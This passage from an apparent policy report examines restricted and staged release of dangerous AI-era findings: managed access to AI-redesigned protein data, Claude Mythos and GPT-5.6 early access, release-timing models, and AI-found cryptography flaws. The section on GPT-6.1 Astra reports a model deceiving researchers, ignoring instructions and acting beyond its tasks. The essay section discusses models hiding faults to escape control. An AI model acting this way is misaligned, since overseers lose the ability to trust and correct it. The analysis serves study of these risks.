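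To decide what to restrict, the authors asked how much each item would add to what a malicious person could already do with public tools. This let them publish more than they could have if they had withheld everything connected with the weakness. Tessa Alexanian, one of the authors, described three tiers of restricted material:

1. The redesigned protein sequences.
2. The same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software had flagged.
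3. The code for repeating the whole process.

Alexanian thought the sequences might save a malicious person some work, and that the screening results or the finished code could save more. She did not suggest that publishing them would lead to a surge in misuse.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, handles the requests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) launched IBBIS in February 2024, after Horvitz and Wittmann had found the weakness, as an independent body to be based in Geneva.

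Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts then reviews the request, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Alexanian said the team modelled the process on the checks that DNA suppliers make on their customers, and looks for reasons to exclude people rather than requiring them to prove exceptional merit. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either a link to a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives anyone it turns down a list of reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree.

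Successful applicants sign an agreement that is suited to the material they receive and includes a promise not to disclose it. This protects the data but could make criticism harder, because a researcher who finds a mistake in the restricted results may be able to describe it publicly but not show the evidence.

The arrangement has no end date, whereas secrecy about a software flaw usually ends after the flaw is fixed. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, but Microsoft describes no test or timetable for deciding when it has. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material and reviewing requests indefinitely. Horvitz took the idea from a Stanford University study of AI that is meant to run for a hundred years.

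There appears to be no public count of how many people have requested or received access. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is as accommodating as Alexanian hoped, or whether anyone has used the material to check the results. IBBIS is also less independent of the study than a third party could be, since Alexanian is its technical lead and Microsoft funds the scheme. A yearly report of requests and refusals, with reasons, would address part of this concern without revealing anything sensitive.

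### What the reviewers wanted

Before submitting the paper, the authors consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some urged them to publish everything so that people could build defences, while others thought they should share very little.

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, another author, described the effect of this disagreement at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Reviewers' opinions depended on their own tolerance for risk, and the most cautious could have the most influence, because authors keep removing information until everybody is satisfied. Suppose a paper has 20 sensitive details and five reviewers each object to two, with no overlap. Each reviewer would accept the paper with 18 details, but satisfying all five would leave only ten.

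By contrast, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models of proteins, told the same workshop that the company's outside experts had agreed fairly easily about one of its models. The company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. Diggans wanted the field to agree on formal categories for dangerous information, so that reviewers would at least be arguing about the same thing.

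The team withheld some details from its submission to Science and explained why, but the reviewers asked for them. The Tech reports that the journal rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it.

The authors then proposed restricted access, and Science accepted it. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiers of access for dangerous information. Approved researchers can try to reproduce the study, but most readers have to rely on the reviewers and on what those researchers report. This is a weaker check than open access, but a stronger one than a promise to answer reasonable requests, because the authors do not choose who gets the data.

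As with DeepSeek-R1, peer review made more information public. Alexanian said that the Science paper restored a lot of information missing from the December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. Still, in January 2025, researchers who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design told Alexanian that they found the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings, which had contained little data. The authors could therefore alert the field to the problem well before they settled how to share the rest.

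### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

Science had faced a similar choice in 2011, when no organisation like IBBIS was available. Two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to Nature.

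In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government passed the recommendation on to the journals and said it was working on a way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

It could not set up such a system in time, for several reasons:

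- **Selection.** Nobody had agreed who counted as a legitimate user, who would judge requests or who would be responsible for a leak.
- **Export law.** As with AI technology, export rules largely exempted openly published research. Details sent privately to selected foreigners could lose that exemption and need a licence. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain one even to submit the full paper to Science.
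- **International trust.** Countries affected by bird flu had agreed only in 2011 on a framework for sharing virus samples in return for benefits such as vaccines. Withholding results from them could have damaged that cooperation.
- **Urgency.** Health agencies wanted to know which changes to look for in viruses circulating among birds.

Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that redaction was not workable for these two papers and favoured publishing them in full after a delay. In March, the US board considered revised versions and changed its position, supporting full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The board judged that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might improve disease surveillance. Nature published Kawaoka's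 paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

Microsoft's team had several advantages over the people who tried to arrange selective sharing in 2012. It wanted restrictions, could pay for them and had more than a year to design them. Suppliers had already received the fix, so waiting for the paper did not leave them defenceless. The restricted material was also easier to separate from the findings. Readers can understand that screening had a weakness without seeing thousands of sequences, but the main finding of the H5N1 papers was the mutations themselves. The IBBIS scheme shows that selective sharing can work for data and code, but it has not been tried on a short, memorable result that health agencies around the world urgently need.

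### Objections and replies

Some scientists dislike giving any committee the power to choose who may check a result. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that openness should be the default and controlled access an exception for very specific needs. If the likely harm greatly outweighs the benefit, he would rather researchers consider not doing the work. Other participants asked who would define a legitimate user. The protein-screening paper's answer is to publish the criteria, make them easy to meet and explain each refusal. This limits arbitrary decisions, but an applicant who disputes a refusal apparently has to take it back to IBBIS, so a separate appeals panel would be a better safeguard.

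Cost is a more serious obstacle to copying the scheme. Jaime Yassif of NTI warned the workshop that managed access would be expensive and that academic researchers and small start-ups could not pay for it alone. Microsoft's endowment solves this problem for one paper, but Yassif thought governments should help fund such systems more widely. Sharing one service would also help with the cost, and Alexanian said IBBIS was already discussing a similar process with other teams that had sensitive data. Wittmann hoped those teams could avoid the year and a half Microsoft's team had spent on the problem.

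Access rules that rely on recognisable institutions may also favour researchers in rich countries. A reviewer can easily verify someone at a famous university, but may need more time to verify an equally qualified person at a small institute abroad. Valda Vinson, an editor at Science, raised the problem of fairness at the workshop and suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design access rules. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (January 2026) has two main principles, fair access and matching restrictions to risk. IBBIS accepts explanations from applicants without an affiliation, which helps, but only approval figures by country could show whether access is equal in practice.

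A last objection is that other people can repeat the study without permission, because the team used open-source tools. The authors accepted this. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, who worked on the fix, argued that there was no point in shutting out people who could reproduce the experiment within a few hours, but no reason to make it easy for everyone else. The restriction is therefore aimed at people who could use the finished sequences or code but not produce them, which is the group in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". That group may shrink as the public tools become easier to use.

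The same progress can make the fix out of date. Diggans noted in October 2025 that the design tools in the study were already two years old, and wanted someone to repeat the test every six months. The consortium that now coordinates such work has already handled another possible weakness, which a different research team found. Alexanian and colleagues report that the consortium has drawn up agreements for sharing data and is setting up a permanent working group, so that researchers who find other gaps will know whom to tell.

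## Claude Mythos, GPT-5.6 and release to selected users first

Microsoft's team warned a few dozen DNA suppliers about one weakness before it told the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of weaknesses in software. This is defender-first access, a staged release in which selected security teams get a model before everyone else. In June the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of approved customers. Early access protects people only if the chosen defenders fix the weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model.

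### Who got Claude Mythos, and on what terms

Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from about the end of June. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but did not release it to the public. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

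The first outside users got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners. Three sell cloud computing (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four make devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), and two are security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

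Partners used the model through hosted services and did not receive its weights. They paid $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover this use and $4 million in donations to groups working on open-source software security.

Google had access to Mythos even though it develops rival models, so Anthropic was not simply trying to keep the model from its competitors. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Mythos through their cloud services, so the programme had commercial value. Commey points out that a company that hosts a model keeps its subscription income, usage data and control over products built on the model, whether or not the restriction gives defenders useful time. Conversely, a company may release a model's weights to weaken a competitor while other people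 suffer the harm from misuse.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the new organisations first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and that many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that organisation could affect more than 100 million people.

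Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand of them. Its benefits extended further, because a repair by Apple or Microsoft protects everyone who installs the update. A hospital that runs software written by a small local supplier would benefit much less.

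### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Some of the flaws Mythos found were in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic did not say in its June announcement how many flaws the partners had fixed, but it said the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and repairing them.

After finding a flaw, people have to confirm that it is real, tell the maintainer privately, write a fix, test that the fix breaks nothing else, and persuade users to install it. Many partners used Mythos to help write fixes, but the process still depended on volunteer maintainers having time and on organizations such as hospitals being willing to restart their servers.

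A long list of discoveries can therefore leave most users no safer. Suppose partners report 5,000 flaws and maintainers fix 200, or 4%. The danger might fall by more than 4%, because maintainers tend to fix the most serious flaws first, but an attacker who gets a similar model could still look for the other 4,800.

Several organisations have tried to speed up repairs. Anthropic sold a separate product, Claude Security, which used its public models to scan code and suggest fixes, and it began talks with other groups about repairing open-source software on a larger scale. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects flaws found with AI, checks them, and passes them to government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly the flaws were repaired.

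### When the public got a comparable model

Anthropic has limited every version of Mythos to organisations it has vetted, but it has released a similar model, Claude Fable, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or weaken its answers in risky areas such as hacking and biology. The first version, Fable 5, was out by June 2026, about two months after Glasswing began. The public therefore got most of the model's general ability fairly soon, without its full hacking ability.

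The US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Nobody could have withdrawn the models this way if their weights had already been public. But the suspension took a tool away from the defenders Anthropic had chosen, and Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption.

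By December, security teams could apply to use Mythos 5.2 for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price. By default, Anthropic keeps records of their use for 30 days to check for misuse.

Other models caught up with the early versions of Mythos in hacking. AISI had named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as the two models that made unusually large jumps in April. Claude Opus 5.5 later scored 67.6% on one of Anthropic's hacking tests with the safeguards off, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. With the safeguards on, ordinary customers could not use all of that ability.

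Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Open-weight models may be close to that level. In October, Epoch AI estimated that they lagged closed models in hacking by six to seven months, so the best of them were then roughly level with closed models from March or April. This estimate is too rough to show that any particular open-weight model equals Mythos Preview.

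Safeguards on public models can also hinder defenders who are not on a vetted list. In July, Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Commey recounts that its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves, which also kept the records private. Hugging Face advised other organisations to keep a vetted model of their own ready for such work, but did not ask for weaker safeguards.

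### Government approval for GPT-5.6 and the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the US government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of trusted partners before wider release. The government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The request came out of talks with two offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

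Anthropic chose the partners for Glasswing, while officials made the final decision on who got access to GPT-5.6. Giving officials the final say removes the objection that defender-first access lets a company favour its friends and best customers, but it adds the risk that officials will favour their own. It can also be slow. If an office could check 20 customers a week, for example, the thousandth applicant would wait almost a year.

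OpenAI held back a later model for a different reason. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company dropped the launch after internal tests in which the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar calls this a cancellation, but *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) calls it a delay.

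Vetting customers would have done little about these faults. It works when the danger comes from the user, because a trustworthy bank will not use the model to steal from another bank. If the model itself acts without permission, the bank using it is harmed first. Careful customers might notice the problem sooner, but OpenAI's staff had already noticed it.

### Commey's model of who withholding delays

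Commey models four options for a developer whose AI system is useful for both attack and defence. The developer can keep the system under controlled access, or give selected defenders a head start and then release the weights to everyone. It can also release the weights immediately with safeguards, or release them with almost none. Anthropic's approach falls between the first two options, because the company widened access over time but did not release the weights.

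In Commey's illustrative example, sophisticated attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute (a rate of λS = 0.95 a year), and defenders without access wait an average of 1.43 years (λD = 0.70 a year).

To compare the two groups over the whole future, Commey adds up the time that each can expect to have a substitute, and counts later access for less than earlier access. With a discount rate ρ, the total is:

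discounted access = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Commey sets ρ at 0.35 a year, so a day of access one year from now counts for about 70% of a day of access today. Permanent access from the start would total 1 ÷ 0.35, or 2.86 years. Attackers get 0.95 ÷ (0.35 × 1.30) = 2.09 years, and defenders get 0.70 ÷ (0.35 × 1.05) = 1.90 years. Withholding the model leaves attackers ahead by about 0.18 years, or roughly two months.

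The total always rises with λ, so restriction favours attackers exactly when λS is greater than λD (Proposition 1 of the paper). The discount rate affects the size of the advantage but not which side has it.

### The chance of a useful head start

A defender-first release is meant to change this balance by giving some defenders the model immediately. The model protects them only if they use it to find flaws, repair those flaws and install the repairs. Commey gives this work its own rate, μ, and says that a head start succeeds only if the defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the model is released publicly.

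Proposition 5 gives the chance of success for a window of τ years:

chance = μ ÷ (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The formula has two parts. The first, μ ÷ (μ + λS), is the chance that defenders beat attackers if the race has no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. Commey derives the formula by taking each moment in the window, multiplying the chance that the defenders finish at that moment by the chance that the attackers have not yet finished, and adding up the results.

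Suppose defenders take three months on average, so that μ is 4 a year, and λS is 0.95. Without a time limit, their chance of finishing first is 4 ÷ 4.95, or 81%. The chance that either side finishes within a three-month window is 1 − e^(−4.95 × 0.25), or 71%. Multiplying the two gives defenders a 57% chance of finishing first within the window. In a six-month window, the chance that either side finishes rises to 92%, and the defenders' chance of success rises to 74%.

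The three-month window can fail in two ways. In 14% of cases, attackers get a substitute first. In another 29%, neither side has finished by the public release, and a longer window would turn most of these cases into successes. Extending the window to six months raises the chance of success by 17 percentage points, but extending it from six months to a year adds only about 6 more.

The defenders' speed matters as much as the length of the window. Commey uses a baseline of 2.5 for μ and tests values from 1 to 4.

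| Average time defenders need | μ | 3-month window | 6-month window | 1-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 51% |
| 4.8 months (baseline) | 2.5 | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 3 months | 4 | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |

If defenders are slow and attackers fast, even a long window achieves almost nothing. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited one does hardly any better.

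The same formula shows how slow approval hurts defenders. If officials take one month of a three-month window to clear a defender, the defender has two months left, while attackers search for all three. With μ at 4, the delay lowers the chance of success from 57% to 42%.

Repairs could also be slower than anything in the table. Suppose the maintainers in the earlier example took a month to fix 200 of the 5,000 flaws. That is 4% a month, or a rate of about 0.5 a year, half the lowest rate in the table. At that rate, a six-month window would succeed about 18% of the time.

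Commey therefore recommends tying the public release to milestones, such as tested repairs and protected systems, rather than to a date. But a developer could not wait indefinitely, because rivals may release a comparable model before the repairs are finished.

### What the model assumes

The results depend on several simplifications:

- **Constant rates.** An attacker who has searched for a year is no closer to success than one who started this morning. In reality, people learn from failure, and training gets cheaper.
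- **Independence.** One group's success tells nothing about another's, which would not be true after a leak.
- **All or nothing.** A group either has an adequate substitute or has none. A weaker model that can do part of the job does not count.
- **A single deployment.** One representative defender stands for all of them. The formula for the head start leaves out failed repairs, uneven installation and leaks by the chosen partners.
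- **A fixed plan.** The developer announces its dates and keeps to them.

Every number in the worked example is also an assumption. Nobody has measured λS, λD or μ for a real model. The formulas are most useful for showing which facts a developer would need before claiming that a restriction gains time.

### Why faster attackers do not settle the case for release

In Commey's baseline, attackers are faster than defenders, but the best-scoring policy still gives defenders a head start of about 1.7 years. Open weights with safeguards come a close second, followed by controlled access, and weights with almost no restrictions come last. The baseline therefore contradicts the rule that a developer should publish whenever λS is greater than λD.

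One reason is that λS leaves out opportunists, who would get nearly the full benefit of the model if it were released publicly. If there are many of them, the harm they do can outweigh everything defenders gain.

Attackers may also get more out of the same model. Suppose attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, and the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders. After a year, 13.5% of attackers still lack a substitute, compared with 61% of defenders. Release would then give new access to a smaller share of attackers than defenders, but it would add more capability to the average attacker (5 × 0.135 = 0.68 units) than to the average defender (0.61 units).

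Nobody can take back published weights. Commey includes a one-off penalty for this, and a large enough penalty makes controlled access better no matter how fast attackers are. Publishing weights also has benefits that have little to do with security, such as privacy, competition and the freedom to run a model without asking a company.

To see how much these factors matter, Commey scored the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards ranked first in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and nearly unrestricted weights in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access ranked first in 32% and open weights with safeguards in 33%.

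In Commey's model, safeguards can be worth the trouble they cause defenders because they stop some opportunists. This holds even though Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights.

### Why a lag between models is not an attacker's waiting time

A published lag between closed and open-weight models measures the time between the release dates of two models. An attacker's wait can be shorter or longer, so the lag doesn't give λS directly. If a lag of six months were used anyway, the rate would be 2 a year, and a six-month window with μ at 4 would succeed 63% of the time instead of 74%.

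Defenders' head start can be shorter than the wait for open weights, because attackers can steal a model, distil it, or buy hosted access through an intermediary who hides their identity. A state agency might have a substitute before any comparable open-weight model exists.

Other attackers have to wait longer, because not everyone who can download a model has the hardware to run it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights 11 days later, but recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A small criminal group would have to rent the chips, pay a company that hosts the model, or wait for a smaller version. It would then need people who could turn the model's answers into a working attack.

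Estimates of lags also usually come from test scores, and a score on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Commey argues that somebody would have to measure directly how long attackers wait, and how long defenders take to obtain a usable model and turn it into working protection. No public record of this exists. Developers could start one by noting when they announced each model, when people could use it on a hosted service, when the weights appeared, and when particular groups began using it.

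### Waiting periods before internal use

Releasing a model only to selected customers does not limit the developer's own use of it. Anthropic used Mythos for six weeks before its partners did. A leading laboratory's internal use matters more as AI does more of the research, because each model can help build a stronger one. In late 2026 Anthropic proposed limits on internal use too.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable but that companies should slow down. His essay described several different delays, which are easy to confuse:

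| Delay | What waits | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Under way |
| General release | New frontier models | Until Anthropic's misuse filters improve | Under way |
| Anthropic's research wait | Use of each new frontier model to improve later models | 14 days after training | An experiment |
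| Proposed legal wait | The same use, at every leading company | 60 to 90 days at first | A proposal to lawmakers |

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety work, and could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

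Anthropic paused general release for a different reason. Amodei wrote that the filters that detect misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

Under the proposed law, a government agency could make the 60-to-90-day wait much longer. The wait would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and only to using them to improve future models. During the wait, a company could still sell the model to customers or test its safety.

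### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects with its own model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives two milestones. The first is when AI does all the work of AI research, and the second is when it can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to the first milestone | Delay to the second milestone |
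|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods with the models they already have, and the next training run benefits from what they learn.

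A wait that applies to every new model causes a longer delay than a single wait. If one model starts helping with research two weeks late, the next arrives a little later, and then has to wait two weeks itself. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate how much repeated waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. Research slows only a little during each wait, because the best model already in use is almost as good as the new one.

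These estimates agree, but they are not independent because they come from one model. Lifland says they are very uncertain. The figures for the longer wait also generously assume that it applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only significantly better models.

Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had written in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. They estimate that his proposal would add about four months. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared AI development to driving through fog near a cliff at 90 kilometres an hour, and thought that 14 days amounted to slowing down to 85.

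Lifland is more positive about waiting periods. He thinks the 14-day experiment is good practice for longer ones, but he wants an immediate pause in research and an agreement with China. In the long term, Amodei prefers to block models that become more capable without becoming correspondingly safer, while Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies may use for AI research. A cap does not require judging whether a model is safe, which experts cannot yet measure well.

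A company that waits alone may also lose ground to its rivals. With a lead of several months, it would give up little by waiting 14 days but a lot by waiting 90, so it makes sense to require the longer period by law. However, a US law would not bind laboratories in China.

### The gap between insiders and everyone else

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding models back from the public can make the world less safe unless the company also slows its own use of them. Its author worries mainly that AI will escape human control or that a few people will use it to seize power, and thinks the decisive step in either case would probably happen inside a company.

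The argument is that a safety check just before public release comes too late. A company uses a new model to build the next one, so a model with harmful aims may pass them on. By the time the company considers releasing a model powerful enough to take control, that model may be able to hide its faults, or people may find it too useful to withhold.

The delay also causes problems. Politicians and voters judge AI by the products they can use, so they underestimate what companies' unreleased models can do. Outside safety researchers have to study older models. People inside the company gain an advantage over everyone else, which grows if AI is speeding up their research. The author thinks programmes like Glasswing provide few of the benefits of public release, because most people still cannot see for themselves what the model can do.

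The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports this argument. Commey reports that OpenAI's investigation attributed the attack mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, in hacking tests with reduced safeguards. Restricting who could buy the model would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had not offered it to anybody. Commey adds that the case does not show that a public release would have prevented it either.

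The essay's author concedes that delaying a public release probably reduces the danger of misuse in the short term. The author thought Mythos was not dangerous enough to justify the wait, but biological weapons could be a stronger reason for delay than hacking because they are harder to defend against. Public release also helps rival developers, who can use the model for their own research or distil it. The author considers this possibly the biggest drawback, although safeguards against using a model for AI research might reduce it.

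Another reply is that delaying releases may be the first step towards delaying development. Anthropic's history offers a little evidence for this. Anthropic first limited who outside the company could use Mythos, and by November it was also limiting its own use of new models. But the internal limit was two weeks, while the public had waited months for Fable and still could not use Mythos, so the gap between internal and public access remained large.

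In a footnote, the author suggests that if a model can do most or all of AI research, the company should release it to the public before using it for its own research, the reverse of the usual order. A long enough waiting period before internal use could have a similar effect. If Anthropic finished training Mythos around 24 February, a 14-day wait would have let it use the model for research 28 days before its Glasswing partners received it. With a 60-day wait, the partners would have had the model for 18 days before Anthropic's researchers could use it to build the next one.

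## Weaknesses that AI found in cryptography, and who was told first

In late 2026, Anthropic's unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure, and so did OpenAI's. The companies borrowed from coordinated disclosure, the software security practice of telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public. That practice is designed for fixes that take weeks or months, but replacing widely used cryptography takes years.

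### How coordinated disclosure works

A researcher who finds a software flaw usually follows these steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, and the two sides discuss when to publish.
3. The maker writes and tests a fix. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator helps them release their fixes together.
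4. The maker releases the fix with a short warning to users.
5. The researcher publishes the details, often after users have had some time to install the fix.

Many researchers set a deadline for publishing the flaws they find. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such reports for decades, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they do, the team waits another 30 days before it publishes the technical details.

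The deadline exists because the maker pays for the fix, while its users bear most of the risk of delay. Without a deadline, the maker could postpone the fix indefinitely, and someone else might find the flaw in the meantime. If the deadline is too short, attackers get the details before users are protected.

A leak tested these arrangements in October 2026. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to examine PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and had reported two critical flaws. PHP released fixes on 21 October, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommended them the same day. But news of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would outpace the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation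 and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation.

The leak caused disruption, but website operators could end the danger by installing an update, an option that users of a broken cryptographic system may not have.

### The lattice results of November 2026

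Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers but that a large enough quantum computer could solve. No such machine exists yet, but governments and companies are already moving to "post-quantum" systems that should resist one. Two of the main US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

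On 16 November Anthropic sent draft results about lattices to independent cryptographers and the US government. It published four papers on 30 November. One described a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind the two standards, and the other three strengthened confidence in a slower alternative, as Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even their weakest versions. Older attacks need much less computation, and even those are far from practical.

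The result matters because the time the new attack needs grows more slowly with the size of the problem. Suppose an old attack takes 1,000 years at the size now in use, and a thousand times longer with each doubling of that size. A new attack takes a billion years at today's size, but only twice as long with each doubling. The new attack is slower at today's size and becomes faster only after three doublings. Anthropic's result is of this kind, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the relevant size fixed. CIRG expects other people to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will ever reduce the computation needed to break a real system.

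The panel advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum systems, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older ones. It recommended the highest security level that each application can support, and encouraged combining schemes based on different mathematics. It also wanted NIST, the US standards agency, to approve a wider range of schemes, even if some are less efficient.

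CIRG asked AI laboratories to work with cryptographers and to share what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. People who report software flaws rarely list the programs that turned out to be sound, but an engineer choosing a replacement would want to know that a strong model had worked on one candidate for weeks without finding a weakness. However, a list of failed attempts also saves attackers from repeating them.

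The best time to find a weakness is before a scheme becomes a standard, as an earlier case shows. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was still evaluating. It reduced the work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme, according to Birch (2026) in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*. There was no large body of users to move to another scheme.

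### Two weeks of rumours

The embargo lasted fourteen days, which is short by the standards of software security, but word of the discovery still leaked. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumours built up throughout the two weeks, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote that he had seen a very significant result that did not concern RSA.

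The rumours spread fastest over the last weekend. On Saturday 28 November the Guardian reported that leading laboratories had important findings about cryptography. An Anthropic engineer then shared a link to a statement that CIRG had not yet published. Readers could tell from the statement that something was coming, but not how serious it was. Elon Musk said he was hearing the RSA rumour too. On Monday morning Germany's cyber security agency announced that its experts were examining the claim, as Tangermann (2026) recounts in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*. One widely shared post predicted that anyone would be able to impersonate any website. The papers calmed these fears on Monday evening, as Pearl (2026) described in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*.

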